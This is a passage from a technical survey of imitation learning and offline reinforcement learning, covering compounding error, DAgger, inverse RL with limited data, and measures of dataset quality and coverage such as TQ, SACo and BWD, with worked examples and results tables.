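When mistakes are rare, the expected loss is about εH²/2. With one mistake in 1,000 choices, a run of 10 steps loses 0.055 on average, a run of 100 steps loses 4.9, and a run of 1,000 steps loses 368. If the policy got back on track after every mistake and lost only that step, the losses would be 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Researchers call the faster growth without recovery compounding error. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state the general bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A policy that disagrees with the expert at rate ε in the states the expert visits can lose up to H²ε, and on some problems the loss does grow that fast.

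The error rate ε depends on the size of the dataset. A state that the expert reaches with probability p is missing from all N recorded runs with probability (1−p)^N. The chance of meeting that state and having no recording of it is p(1−p)^N, which is at most about 0.37/N for any p. Summing over S states gives an error rate on the order of S/N, and multiplying by H² gives a loss on the order of S·H²/N. Rajaraman and colleagues proved this bound for BC of a deterministic expert. They also proved that no algorithm with only the expert's runs can guarantee a smaller loss, apart from constant factors, so the worst-case limit in this setting comes from the data rather than from BC.

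The H² needs some care, though. One factor of H is there because the return itself can grow with the length of the run. The other comes from allowing the expert a different rule at every step, which multiplies what there is to learn. Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that the bounds can be nearly independent of the horizon when the learner can represent the expert's policy accurately, as Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*

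Errors can compound much faster when actions are continuous. If a deviation doubles at each step, an error of 0.001 grows to about 1 in ten steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that on some problems the loss can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the imitation error on the expert's states is as small as the amount of data allows. Longer demonstrations, even infinitely long ones, do not help on these problems.

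Robot programmers often respond to compounding error by having the policy choose several actions at a time. If each decision covers ten steps, a run of 100 steps needs only ten decisions, so the policy reacts to unfamiliar states less often. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes compounding error as a common argument for this practice. However, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success unless the demonstrations cover the states that the robot meets when it acts for itself.

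### Labels for the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed collecting the missing data with DAgger (dataset aggregation). The method first clones the expert. It then runs the cloned policy, asks the expert what to do in each state the policy reached, adds those answers to the dataset, and trains a new policy on the whole dataset. After several rounds, the dataset includes states that the learner reaches by making mistakes, along with the expert's actions for recovering from them. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in a car racing game, where a policy that drifts toward the edge of the track needs examples of steering back.

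The proof that this helps replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Imagine a run in which the learner makes the first t choices and the expert makes the rest. Giving the learner one more choice matters only if it disagrees with the expert at that step. Let u be the most that one wrong action can cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The swap then costs at most u times the probability of disagreement. After H swaps the learner makes every choice, and its total loss is at most

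u·H·ε

where ε is the rate of disagreement in states that the learner itself reaches. With 100 steps, an error rate of 0.001 and an expert who can always limit the damage to 5, the loss is at most 0.5. The bound for BC at the same error rate is 10.

DAgger needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to the horizon to find a policy with this kind of guarantee. Its error rate depends on how well a single policy can imitate the expert on all the collected states, so a learner too simple to copy both the expert's normal driving and the expert's corrections will keep making mistakes.

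Recordings of the expert alone can't replace these labels. Two drivers may behave identically in the middle of the lane even if only one of them knows how to recover from a skid. If neither ever skids, no number of recordings will show which one can recover.

The value of u matters as much as the labels. It is small on a wide road, where the expert can undo a wrong turn of the wheel in a few steps, but close to H at a cliff edge, where the mistake is irreversible. The error bound then grows with H² again. This is why Rajaraman and colleagues could prove that the S·H²/N limit holds even for a learner that can query the expert during N runs of its own. Some states will not come up in those runs, and if a wrong action there is irreversible, later advice can't help. DAgger therefore has no advantage over BC in the worst case, and improves on it only in tasks where recovery is possible.

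### Where the other actions lead

Knowledge of the dynamics, meaning which state follows each action, can partly replace expert recordings. Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm that copies the expert in every state found in the recordings and, in the remaining states, chooses actions so that the states it visits match the expert's as closely as possible. The loss falls to the order of S·H^(3/2)/N, a tenfold improvement over BC at H = 100. The lower bound with known dynamics is S·H/N.

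IRL depends even more on knowing the dynamics, because a reward explains the expert's behavior only if the alternatives would have led to less reward. Viano and colleagues note that the early methods of Abbeel and Ng (2004) and Ziebart and colleagues (2008) assumed the learner either knew the dynamics or could interact with the environment.

Inverse RL usually guesses a reward, finds a good policy for it, compares the policy's runs with the expert's, and changes the reward to favor the expert more. Jarboui and Perchet (2021), in *Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this loop needs new runs both to train the policy and to compare it with the expert, and no new runs are available offline. Their method estimates the dynamics from exploratory background data, trains the policy with a pessimistic algorithm, and trains a generator to produce the states the policy would visit.

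### Which rewards explain the expert

Even when the dynamics are known perfectly, many rewards explain the same behavior. For example, a reward of 0 everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Theorists therefore try to find the whole set of rewards under which the expert is optimal, called the feasible set. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) shows how much of this set can be learned from a fixed dataset.

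An older definition required the expert to be optimal in every state, which nobody can check without observing the expert in all of them. Lazzati and colleagues require only that the expert's policy have the highest expected return from the usual starting states. The expert's behavior in states it never reaches then doesn't matter, but the dynamics outside the expert's path still do, because other policies can lead there.

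They assume two datasets, one from a deterministic expert and one from a behavior policy that sometimes takes the expert's action wherever the expert goes. Where the behavior policy never took some action, many different dynamics fit the data equally well. The rewards fall into three groups:

- Some explain the expert under all dynamics that fit the data, so they are certainly feasible.
- Some explain the expert under no dynamics that fit, so they are certainly not feasible.
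- The remaining rewards explain the expert under some of these dynamics and not under others, and no amount of further data from the same two policies can settle whether they are feasible.

Lazzati and colleagues proved that no method can make these boundaries tighter. The expert runs used to learn them need only show each state on the expert's path at least once. If the rarest of these states appears in 1% of runs, about 460 runs will include it with 99% probability, and greater accuracy doesn't require more runs. But the background data must provide accurate estimates of the dynamics, so the amount needed grows like 1/ε² for an accuracy of ε.

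With a limited dataset, an algorithm could still put a reward in the wrong group. PIRLO, one of Lazzati and colleagues' two algorithms, uses pessimism to prevent this. It considers all dynamics within a margin of error of the estimate, accepts a reward as certain only if it passes under all of them, and rejects a reward only if it fails under all of them. This requires more data, by a term that grows with H⁶ and increases as the expert's actions become rarer in the background data. The researchers suggest using PIRLO to check rewards from other sources, and they tried it on rewards for highway driving.

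### Why expert-only data bring IRL close to cloning

Without background data, it can be unclear whether a set of rewards explains the recorded behavior. For example, a driver at a fork always takes a toll road to the city, where the run ends. One possible explanation is that the toll costs 1, the free road costs nothing, and reaching the city is worth 3. But no recording shows where the free road goes. If it also goes to the city, a driver with these rewards would take it to avoid the toll, so these rewards may not explain the choice.

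By the same argument, no reward that makes the free road better at the moment of choice is certain to be feasible, because the free road might lead exactly where the toll road does, and then only the immediate reward would matter. Lazzati and colleagues proved in general that, with data from a deterministic expert alone, every reward that is certain to be feasible gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in each state the expert visits. An agent can maximize such a reward in those states by copying the expert, without looking ahead. The learned reward therefore adds little to BC on the expert's path and has the same weakness off the path.

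An IRL algorithm can still output the toll explanation from expert-only data, but to do so it assumes something about the free road that is not in the recordings, perhaps through the form of its reward function or its dynamics model. The assumption may be right, but the data cannot confirm it.

A background run removes the difficulty if it shows where the action the expert rejected would have led, even if the run itself is poor. Suppose somebody took the free road and ended up in a village with a reward of 0. The toll route is then worth 3 − 1 = 2 and the free road 0, so the explanation becomes certain even though the toll road has the lower immediate reward. Lazzati and colleagues proved that this works whenever the dynamics of the rejected action are known and differ from those of the expert's action.

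### How much the background data must cover

An agent that only has to perform like the expert does not need coverage of every rejected action, which would take a lot of data. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (Chang, Uehara and colleagues, 2021) proved an imitation guarantee that requires the background data to cover only the expert's states and actions. Its condition is the same ratio as C*, with the expert in place of the optimal policy. An earlier guarantee required the expert to visit everything that any policy could visit.

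The MILO method first fits a model of the dynamics to the background data. It then gives each state-action pair a penalty that is large where there is little data and the model could be wrong. It then uses the model to search for a policy that avoids the penalties and whose states and actions look like the expert's.

The loss has two parts:

8H² × (average model error on the expert's path) + 2H·√(log(2F/δ) / 2n)

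Here n is the number of expert state-action pairs, F is the number of candidate cost functions, and δ is the tolerated probability of failure. The part of the bound that depends on expert data grows with H, whereas the comparable bound for BC grows with H². With 100 steps, 10,000 expert pairs and a log term equal to 10, the expert-data part is 4.5 out of a possible 100. The BC bound, ignoring constants, is 316, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the maximum of 100.

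The H² factor now applies to the background data. For the model's part of the loss to fall below 1 at H = 100, the average model error on the expert's path must be about one in 80,000. In a problem with 100 states, the formula for that error implies roughly 250 billion samples of each relevant state-action pair. The bound is surely far too conservative for most tasks, but it shows that background data must be plentiful where the expert goes, not merely present.

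Chang and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated humanoid robot, using 100 state-action pairs from an expert and a million samples from a policy that earned 46% of the expert's return. BC on the 100 pairs failed completely. BC on all the data produced a poor policy because it mostly copied the weaker policy's actions. MILO successfully imitated the expert with the same data, so success here depended on both the background data and the algorithm.

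Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for IRL in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*. Their method also learns a penalized model of the dynamics, then looks for the reward whose best policy in that model makes the expert's recorded actions most likely. They prove that errors in the model affect this objective only through the states and actions the expert visits, so the background data need to cover only those.

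This result is compatible with that of Lazzati and colleagues, who need to know where rejected actions lead, because the two guarantee different things. Zeng and colleagues bound how well the reward accounts for the expert's choices, given that the model discourages poorly covered actions. The reward they find may therefore reproduce the expert well and still differ from what the expert wanted, which would matter if somebody used it in a changed environment.

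### When noisy data with rewards beat expert data

If the recordings include rewards, the choice is no longer only between ways of imitating. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared pessimistic offline RL with BC, in theory and in experiments. The theory assumes that no run can return more than 1, as in tasks that the agent either completes or fails. Leaving out logarithms, the upper bounds on the loss are:

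- BC: (C*−1)·H/2 + S·H/N
- Pessimistic offline RL: √(C*·S·H/N) + C*·S·H/N

When the data comes from an optimal expert, C* is 1, the first BC term is zero, and no algorithm can guarantee better than S·H/N. Offline RL therefore has no guaranteed advantage over BC without further assumptions. With a C* of 1.01 and 100 steps, the first BC term is 0.5, half of the highest possible return. More data doesn't reduce this term, because BC copies the flaws of the policy that produced the data, while the bound for offline RL still shrinks to zero as N grows.

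C* can exceed 1 even if the expert never errs. For example, a robot may start from different positions after training and so need data on states that are rare in the recordings. Kumar and colleagues also identify a kind of task where offline RL can do better than BC with near-expert data. In a wide hall almost any direction will do, and the exact action matters only at a doorway. They call states like the doorway critical. Offline RL can use rewards to find a good-enough action in the hall, whereas BC tries to copy the expert's exact actions there. The proof covers one algorithm and assumes the data has the same distribution of states as the optimal policy, so the advantage may not hold in general.

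The paper claims that offline RL on noisy expert data can beat BC on the same amount of clean expert data. This requires a coverage condition with a threshold b: every state-action pair that the optimal policy visits with probability at least b/H must make up at least a fraction b of the data. If H is 100 and b is 0.01, any pair that the optimal policy visits at least one time in 10,000 must make up at least 1% of the dataset. At most 100 pairs can meet this requirement, so the condition suits tasks where good behavior follows a few narrow routes and noise spreads the data evenly along them.

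Under this condition, the bound on the loss grows like √H, compared with H for BC. This rate comes from setting b to about √H/N. Since no run returns more than 1, a bound of √H guarantees nothing by itself. A larger b makes the bound useful. For example, setting b to √(H/N) gives a main term of order (H/N)^(1/4), which is 0.1 for 100 steps and a million samples, but the data must then meet the stricter coverage condition for that b. The theorem is a reason to expect better scaling on long tasks, but the evidence for a large practical advantage comes mainly from the experiments.

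In those experiments, a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer and grasp an object inside. In two longer versions, it first had to clear away an obstacle or close another drawer. The noisy data included failed attempts by a noisy scripted expert. The offline RL method was CQL, with its settings tuned using only the recorded data. The table gives success rates in percent for equal amounts of data.

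| Task | BC, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and grasp | 33.2 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close other drawer, open, grasp | 17.4 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Clear obstacle, open, grasp | 14.5 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

On the obstacle task, switching from BC to CQL on the expert data raised the success rate by 9 points, and then switching CQL to the noisy data raised it by another 62. The noisy data helped both by widening coverage and by including failures that the rewards identified as failures. Without tuning, CQL on the expert data succeeded in 12.3% of attempts, fewer than BC.

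On other tasks the differences with expert data were smaller. In a medium-sized maze with a simulated four-legged robot, tuned CQL scored 55.9 and BC scored 53.2. When the recordings began from more varied places, CQL scored 67.0 and BC 55.2. For a robot hand trained on human demonstrations, BC did better at opening a door (86.3 to 79.1), and CQL did better at hammering (78.1 to 71.0). Neither method ever moved an object to a target. These scores are averages over three training runs, and Kumar and colleagues reported BC's best checkpoint, which favors BC.

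On seven Atari games, CQL with noisy expert data again did much better than BC with expert data. It also beat a method that estimates the value of the behavior policy and improves on it only once. Kumar and colleagues attribute this advantage to stitching, since a single improvement cannot find a good route whose parts the behavior policy rarely combined. Such data favor pessimistic algorithms, as Xiao and colleagues complained, so the results mainly support adding noise to a competent expert when somebody can choose how to collect the data.

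### Matching the expert's return without its habits

BC tries to reproduce all of the expert's choices, including those that make no difference. An alternative is to learn how valuable each action is to the expert and then take any high-value action. Viano and colleagues studied what this requires when the learner has no rewards but has a set of candidate value functions that includes the true one. They showed that this approach can take much less data if the learner can query the expert, but that it can fail offline.

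They use problems like this one. An agent first goes left or right. On the left, one known action earns 1. On the right, either x or y earns 1, depending on which of two environments the agent is in. The expert knows which environment it is in, so both directions are worth 1 to it, but it always goes left. Recordings of the expert are therefore the same in both environments, and both candidate value functions assign the same value to left and right.

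A learner that chooses by value alone turns right half the time and then guesses wrong in half of those cases, so it loses 0.25 on average however many recordings it has. BC would solve this problem from one run by always turning left. Viano and colleagues prove a bound for all offline algorithms by using many starting states, where the learner cannot know which way the expert turns until it has seen that state. The number of expert runs then has to grow like X/ε, where X is roughly the number of states and ε is the allowed loss, even with only two steps and two candidate value functions. For 10,000 states and a loss of 0.1, that is on the order of 100,000 runs.

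An interactive learner can ask the expert what to do on the right. Viano and colleagues give an algorithm, OVI, in which the number of questions the learner asks depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions, not on the number of states. Their argument does not depend on a long horizon, unlike the classical argument for DAgger.

Coverage by the expert also removes the offline difficulty. If the expert sometimes goes right as well, without losing reward, the recordings show whether it takes x or y there. Viano and colleagues proved that an existing offline method can then learn from values, provided that the expert is optimal and its states cover the relevant ones well enough. They do not consider this condition easy to meet in practice. For this kind of learner, an expert that varies its behavior among equally good options is a better teacher than one with fixed habits.

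### Assumptions that real datasets break

Human demonstrations are rarely optimal at every step, so C* = 1 is a convenient limiting case. People also differ from one another and from day to day, whereas Lazzati and colleagues assume one deterministic expert. If two demonstrators pass an obstacle on different sides, no single deterministic policy can produce both paths.

Background data may fail to cover the expert's path. For example, data from a policy that falls over early never includes the later part of a walk, and a million more runs of that policy will add little there. Lazzati and colleagues assume, partly to simplify the analysis, that the behavior policy sometimes takes the expert's action in every state the expert visits. The guarantees of Chang and colleagues and of Zeng and colleagues also depend on coverage along the expert's whole path. With continuous states, the density ratio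 can be infinite even when the recordings come very close to the expert's. Chang and colleagues therefore also use a measure that compares the features of states, which helps only if those features determine what happens next.

The model-based guarantees also require a reliable estimate of the model's error. In practice, researchers train several neural networks and use their disagreement as the estimate. But networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong, especially in regions the data do not cover, where the penalty is needed.

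Another common assumption is that the learner can represent the expert. This may not hold when a small network copies a larger one, or when a robot policy cannot access everything its human operator saw. In experiments on four simple control tasks, Viano and colleagues found that BC and DAgger did well when the learner's network was as wide as the expert's, and got worse as it shrank. The smaller networks lacked capacity, so more expert labels alone would not have closed the gap.

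## Experiments that run many algorithms on many datasets

The proofs describe the worst cases under their conditions. To find out how much quality and coverage matter on ordinary tasks, researchers train several algorithms on many datasets and compare the results. In 2020, *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* proposed describing a dataset by several properties, including how random the policy that collected it was, how long its runs lasted and how many states and actions it covered. In *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Schweighofer, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2021) described each dataset with two numbers, one for quality and one for coverage, and ran nine algorithms on 150 datasets.

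### Two numbers for a dataset

Trajectory quality (TQ) is the average return of the recorded runs, rescaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy found by online training scores 1.

In MountainCar, one of the tasks, a car must swing back and forth to get up a hill. In the first set of recordings, the random return was −200, the best online return was −99.78 and the average return of the replay data was −159.69. The TQ of the replay data is therefore (−159.69 + 200) / (−99.78 + 200) ≈ 0.40.

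State-action coverage (SACo) is a count of distinct state-action pairs, divided by the count in a replay dataset of the same size:

SACo = distinct pairs in the dataset / distinct pairs in the replay data

The MountainCar replay data had 13,740 distinct state-action pairs in 100,000 steps. The random data had 3,315 (SACo 0.24) and the expert data had 2,947 (SACo 0.21). Random actions cover little here because the car gets away from its starting point only after long series of identical actions. In a small grid with a lava barrier, the random data had more distinct pairs than the replay data, 1,842 compared with 1,368 (SACo 1.35). The expert data had only 114 (SACo 0.08).

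Schweighofer and colleagues derive the count of distinct state-action pairs from information theory. They define exploration as the entropy, or unpredictability, of the steps a policy produces. This entropy is the sum of two terms, one for how random the environment's responses are and one for how evenly the policy spreads over state-action pairs. In a deterministic environment, the first term is zero and a second sample of the same pair adds no information, so the number of distinct pairs is a reasonable substitute for the entropy.

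TQ averages over runs, so it gives little weight to a few long, good ones. In CartPole, where the agent earns 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright, an expert supplied 20% of the steps in one mixed dataset. The expert's runs lasted about 500 steps and the random ones about 22, so it supplied only about 40 of some 3,600 runs, and the TQ was 0.01. SACo counts all state-action pairs equally, whereas C* depends only on the pairs that the optimal policy visits.

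### Nine algorithms on 150 datasets

The six tasks were CartPole, MountainCar, two grid worlds, and simplified versions of the Atari games Breakout and Space Invaders. For each task, Schweighofer and colleagues trained DQN online five times. For each run they produced five datasets: a random one, an expert one, a replay one, a mixed one with 80% random and 20% expert steps, and a noisy one from the expert policy with 20% of its actions chosen at random. This gave 150 datasets, with 100,000 steps each for the first four tasks and two million each for the two games. Training each of nine algorithms five times on every dataset took 6,750 runs.

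The first algorithm was BC. DQN and two variants of it learn values without any pessimism. Behavior value estimation (BVE) and a Monte Carlo version of it estimate the value of the behavior policy and then take the action with the highest estimate. The last three, BCQ, CQL and critic regularized regression (CRR), keep the policy close to the data. CRR clones only the recorded actions that its value function rates as good.

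The table gives the published scores of six of the algorithms, averaged over the six tasks. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 1 matches the best online policy.

| Algorithm | Random | Mixed | Noisy | Replay | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| BVE | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| DQN | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| BCQ | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
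| CQL | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| CRR | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.70 |

BC's scores followed TQ closely and had almost no relation to SACo. DQN and its variants needed high SACo to do well, and their scores fell slightly as TQ rose. The constrained methods did well on datasets with high TQ, high SACo or moderate values of both, but their scores correlated only weakly with TQ and more strongly with SACo.

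On the expert data, the constrained methods did no better than BC. This agrees with Rajaraman and colleagues' proof that no algorithm can guarantee less loss than BC when it has only an expert's runs. On the random data, DQN did slightly better than all three constrained methods, which gain little from staying close to a bad policy.

High coverage did not guarantee a high score. The replay data have a SACo of 1 by definition, but on the Breakout replay data DQN scored 0.39, while BCQ and CRR scored 0.98. On the replay data from the lava grid, CQL scored 0.43 and the Monte Carlo method scored 1.10. The algorithms in each comparison had the same data, so the gaps came from the algorithms themselves.

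*Interpretable performance analysis towards offline reinforcement learning* (2021) recommends choosing an algorithm based on data quality. With low-quality data, TR-BCQ, a variant of BCQ, did best on 70% of the games tested. That share fell to 50% with medium-quality data and 30% with high-quality data. For high-quality data, the paper recommends imitation or other methods that stay close to the recorded behavior.

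### How far to trust the scores

Schweighofer and colleagues scored each algorithm by the best policy it produced at any time during training. They tested the policy in the simulator at 500 points, averaged the returns of the five training runs at each point, and took the highest average. Someone with only a dataset can't do this, because finding the best of the 500 policies requires running them.

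The highest of many noisy measurements also tends to be higher than the true score. If the true score were 0.50 throughout training and each measurement had a standard error of 0.05, the best of 500 independent measurements would be about 0.65. The method also hides instability, because an algorithm that does well briefly and then collapses gets the same score as one that stays at that level. This probably favors DQN, whose offline training is the most prone to collapse.

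The nine algorithms also ran with fixed settings, mostly those of their original papers. CQL's penalty had the same strength on expert and random data, although the best strength depends on the data. The largest grid so far, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), covers 114 datasets, with both discrete and continuous actions, and tunes the algorithms extensively. Tuning greatly improved performance over the published settings and changed the ranking of the algorithms, which also depended on which datasets the benchmark included. A ranking of untuned algorithms on six small tasks is therefore weak evidence about which algorithm is best, though the broad difference between BC and value learning is less likely to depend on tuning.

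The labels are also sometimes wrong. The five "expert" datasets for CartPole had average returns of 497, 499, 279, 128 and 109, out of a possible 500. One "expert" dataset for Space Invaders averaged 2.28, below the random policy's 2.83. The last column of the table therefore includes some datasets that are not expert-level. Measuring TQ avoids relying on the labels.

Schweighofer and colleagues describe the six tasks as deterministic, but in the two games the simulator repeats the previous action with a probability of 0.1. When outcomes vary, an agent needs many samples of each state-action pair, and a count of distinct pairs leaves out repeated samples. Counting distinct pairs also works poorly when states are continuous, because nearly every step is then unique. The CartPole replay data, for example, had 95,384 distinct pairs in 100,000 steps.

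To apply SACo to robots, Schweighofer and colleagues divided each dimension of the states and actions into bins, and they used published scores for the algorithms on D4RL. BC again did better on datasets with higher TQ, and SAC did better than a random policy only on datasets with high SACo. But no algorithm came close to the online agent unless much of its data came from an expert. Schweighofer and colleagues suspect that useful robot movements occupy a small, hard-to-reach part of a very large space. If so, the number of distinct pairs is a poor measure of whether a robot dataset covers the pairs that matter.

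### Changing the noise and filling the gaps

Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*, varied the data more gradually. They computed the optimal values for six small tasks, then collected data from policies that followed those values but took a random action with probability ε, which they varied from 0 to 1. They also collected data from other policies, ranging from nearly optimal to deliberately bad, and trained DQN and CQL on each dataset.

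With ε near 0, DQN did badly even though the data were nearly optimal. Its return rose as ε increased, but on some tasks it fell again when almost all the actions were random, because acting almost randomly rarely led to a reward. CQL did well even with ε near 0.

Santos and colleagues then added steps to the datasets until every state-action pair appeared at least once. DQN improved substantially on all six tasks, while CQL gained little. DQN then did better than CQL, especially on data unlike the optimal policy's. One sample of a pair is enough to learn its outcome in these nearly deterministic tasks, but CQL's penalty still discourages pairs that appear only once.

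Full coverage was not always necessary. On MountainCar, DQN reached 0.97 of the best return with data from ε = 0.3, which covered 68% of the state-action pairs, and 0.94 with uniform data, which covered all of them. Full coverage was also not sufficient, because even with every pair present, both algorithms did worse as the data moved further from what an optimal policy would produce.

A small example from the same paper shows how the proportions of state-action pairs in the data can ruin a policy on their own. In state 1, action x gives a reward of 100 and nearly always ends the run, while y gives −10 and leads to state 2. In state 2, x gives −35 and y gives 30. The best policy takes x in state 1 and y in state 2. The learner represents four values with only three adjustable numbers, and its estimate for x in state 2 is always 1.25 times its estimate for x in state 1. It can't fit both true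 values, 100.3 and −35, so its estimates are a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

If x appears equally often in both states, the estimates for x are 22.1 in state 1 and 27.6 in state 2. The estimates for y are 20 and 30, so the agent correctly chooses x in state 1 and y in state 2. If 70% of the samples of x come from state 1, the estimates for x rise to 49.0 and 61.3. The estimate for y in state 1 also rises, to 51.3, because y leads to state 2, where the estimate for x is now 61.3. The agent then chooses wrongly in both states. Both datasets contain every state-action pair, so the difference comes only from the proportions.

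The networks in the six larger tasks could represent the optimal values, so this cannot fully explain the results there. Santos and colleagues suspect that very uneven data slow the spread of value estimates from state to state. They suggest that reweighting or discarding some of the data might help, and other researchers have since tested both ideas.

It is easier to compare a learned policy with both the behavior policy and the optimum when the optimum is known. *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes artificial tasks with a known optimal policy. The researchers blend this policy with a controlled amount of noise to produce datasets of 50,000 steps. They then train BC and IQL on each dataset and measure how much each algorithm improves on the policy that generated the data.

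### Scores that try to predict success

TQ and SACo describe a dataset, but its owner would like to know whether training on it will pay off. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2021), in *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider a company that has many datasets and can afford to work on only some of them. They propose two indicators. The first, estimated relative return improvement (ERI), compares the best recorded run with the average one:

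ERI = (highest return − average return) / average return

The second, estimated action stochasticity (EAS), measures how much the recorded actions vary in similar states. A network is trained to predict the mean and spread of the action in each state, and EAS is the average spread over the dataset. A combined indicator ranks the datasets on both measures and gives the ERI rank twice the weight.

They compared the indicators with how much offline algorithms had improved on each dataset's average return in published results. They used 16 datasets from a simulated industrial control task and 12 from D4RL's robot tasks. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that the indicator ranks the datasets exactly by improvement and 0 means no relation.

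| Datasets | ERI | EAS | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial task, all 16 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Industrial task, without the 5 from a bad policy | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| D4RL robots, 12 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.85 |

The five datasets from a bad policy lowered the correlation for EAS because that policy was worse than random actions, so adding noise to it raised the average return of the data and left less room for improvement. Swazinna and colleagues also measured state coverage simply, as the volume of the box that encloses all recorded states, and found no relation to performance.

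The correlations for ERI look more impressive than they are because the improvement ERI is meant to predict is also divided by the dataset's average return, so a low average raises both numbers. Suppose the best run in each of two datasets returns 100 and an algorithm always learns a policy worth 80. If the average return is 10, ERI is 9 and the improvement is 7. If the average is 50, ERI is 1 and the improvement is 0.6. ERI correctly ranks the two datasets by improvement, even though the algorithm learns an equally good policy from both. Swazinna and colleagues also don't report testing the two-to-one weighting on any datasets other than these 28.

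Asadulaev, Karray and Takac (2025), in *Expert or Not?*, try to predict the final score instead of the improvement. Their target, which they call the oracle score, is the average result of seven offline algorithms on a dataset. Their predictor, the Bellman-Wasserstein distance (BWD), starts from a network that estimates the value of the behavior policy. It then matches recorded actions with random ones in the same states, and calculates a cost for each match:

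cost = Q(s, random action) − (distance between the two actions)²

The BWD is roughly the lowest average cost of any such matching. Two small extra networks compute it in about ten minutes on an ordinary graphics processor, a tenth of the time needed to train a policy fully.

For each of three D4RL robots, BWD ranked the datasets in the same order as the oracle score, except for two Hopper datasets. The medium data had a higher BWD than the medium replay data (306 against 238) but a lower oracle score (62 against 76). The correlation between BWD and the oracle score, calculated from the published values for five datasets per robot, is 0.99 for HalfCheetah, 0.95 for Hopper and above 0.99 for Walker2d.

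The average reward per step does nearly as well, with correlations of 0.97, 0.93 and 0.99 on the same datasets. It ranks the five datasets for each robot in the same order as BWD, including the mistake on Hopper. On a larger set of datasets that Asadulaev and colleagues made, with seven levels of quality per robot, BWD correlated more strongly with the oracle score than the simpler measures did.

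BWD mostly reflects the estimated values, which depend on the rewards in the data, although Asadulaev and colleagues present it as a measure of how far the data are from random behavior. The formula subtracts the distance between actions, and that distance is small compared with BWD. The robots have three or six motors with commands between −1 and 1, so a typical squared distance is on the order of 10, while BWD reaches 1,186 for HalfCheetah.

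BWD values also aren't comparable across robots. HalfCheetah's medium data have a BWD of 469 and an oracle score of 45, while Walker2d's have a BWD of 358 and an oracle score of 77. Someone with a single dataset can't tell from its BWD whether training will succeed.

Ranking datasets by relative improvement can give the opposite order from ranking them by oracle score. Of the 12 robot datasets that Swazinna and colleagues ranked, HalfCheetah's random data had the largest relative improvement, nearly sixteenfold, and its mixture of medium and expert data had the smallest. Asadulaev and colleagues' oracle score is 15 for the random data and 80 for the mixture. A company that wants to improve on a bad process would therefore choose the random data, and one that needs a good policy would choose the mixture. The improvement from random data is also hard to predict, since it was about 4.5-fold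 on Walker2d and close to zero on Hopper.

Measures based on returns can also miss differences between datasets that affect performance. *Putting Data at the Centre of Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares datasets that have almost the same distribution of returns but very different coverage of joint states and actions. The same algorithm got significantly different results from them. In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), a study of scheduling, SACo was the only measure that correlated significantly with performance.

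Researchers can predict more about a single dataset after training on it, even before using the policy. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates a policy's value from the recorded data alone and uses the estimates to choose an algorithm's settings. The estimates correlated with actual returns at 0.93 on HalfCheetah and 0.70 on Hopper. This partly solves the problem of choosing among 500 policies without a simulator, but it requires training first. Some measures computed before training can rank datasets for the same task, but none has a threshold above which success is likely on a new one.

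### What a correlation can show about causes

Datasets that differ in coverage usually differ in other ways too. In *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, Brunnbauer, Lemmel and colleagues (2024) studied large crowds of agents in which each agent's reward depends on how the others are distributed. They made 100 datasets by drawing between 1,000 and 100,000 trajectories from three larger ones. Performance correlated strongly with coverage and only weakly with trajectory quality, except at the extremes. But a dataset with more trajectories normally contains more distinct state-action pairs, so the correlation with coverage could partly be an effect of size.

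The task can also produce a correlation between SACo and performance, because in the grid of Schweighofer and colleagues it affects both a dataset's SACo and how easy it is to do well. The 150 datasets come from only 30 combinations of task and collection method, so they provide far fewer than 150 independent comparisons.

Comparing datasets within one task removes that problem. In Breakout, replacing a fifth of the random steps with expert steps raised BVE's score from 0.33 to 0.73 and BCQ's from 0.16 to 0.57, while CQL and DQN did not improve. The task and the algorithms stayed the same, so the expert steps caused the gains. Yet TQ rose only from 0 to 0.02 and SACo from 0.25 to 0.29. The gains probably depended on which state-action pairs the expert added, and neither measure captures that.

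Santos and colleagues provide stronger evidence about coverage because they changed it directly, by adding missing pairs to the original data. Their results show that missing pairs caused much of DQN's failure on those tasks. Adding the pairs made little difference for CQL, so the effect of coverage depends on the algorithm.

The best score on a dataset is only a lower bound on the performance the data allow. On the random Breakout data, all nine algorithms scored 0.33 or less, either because the data contain too little information to do better or because none of the nine can extract the information that is there.

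## Experiments that change how the data are collected

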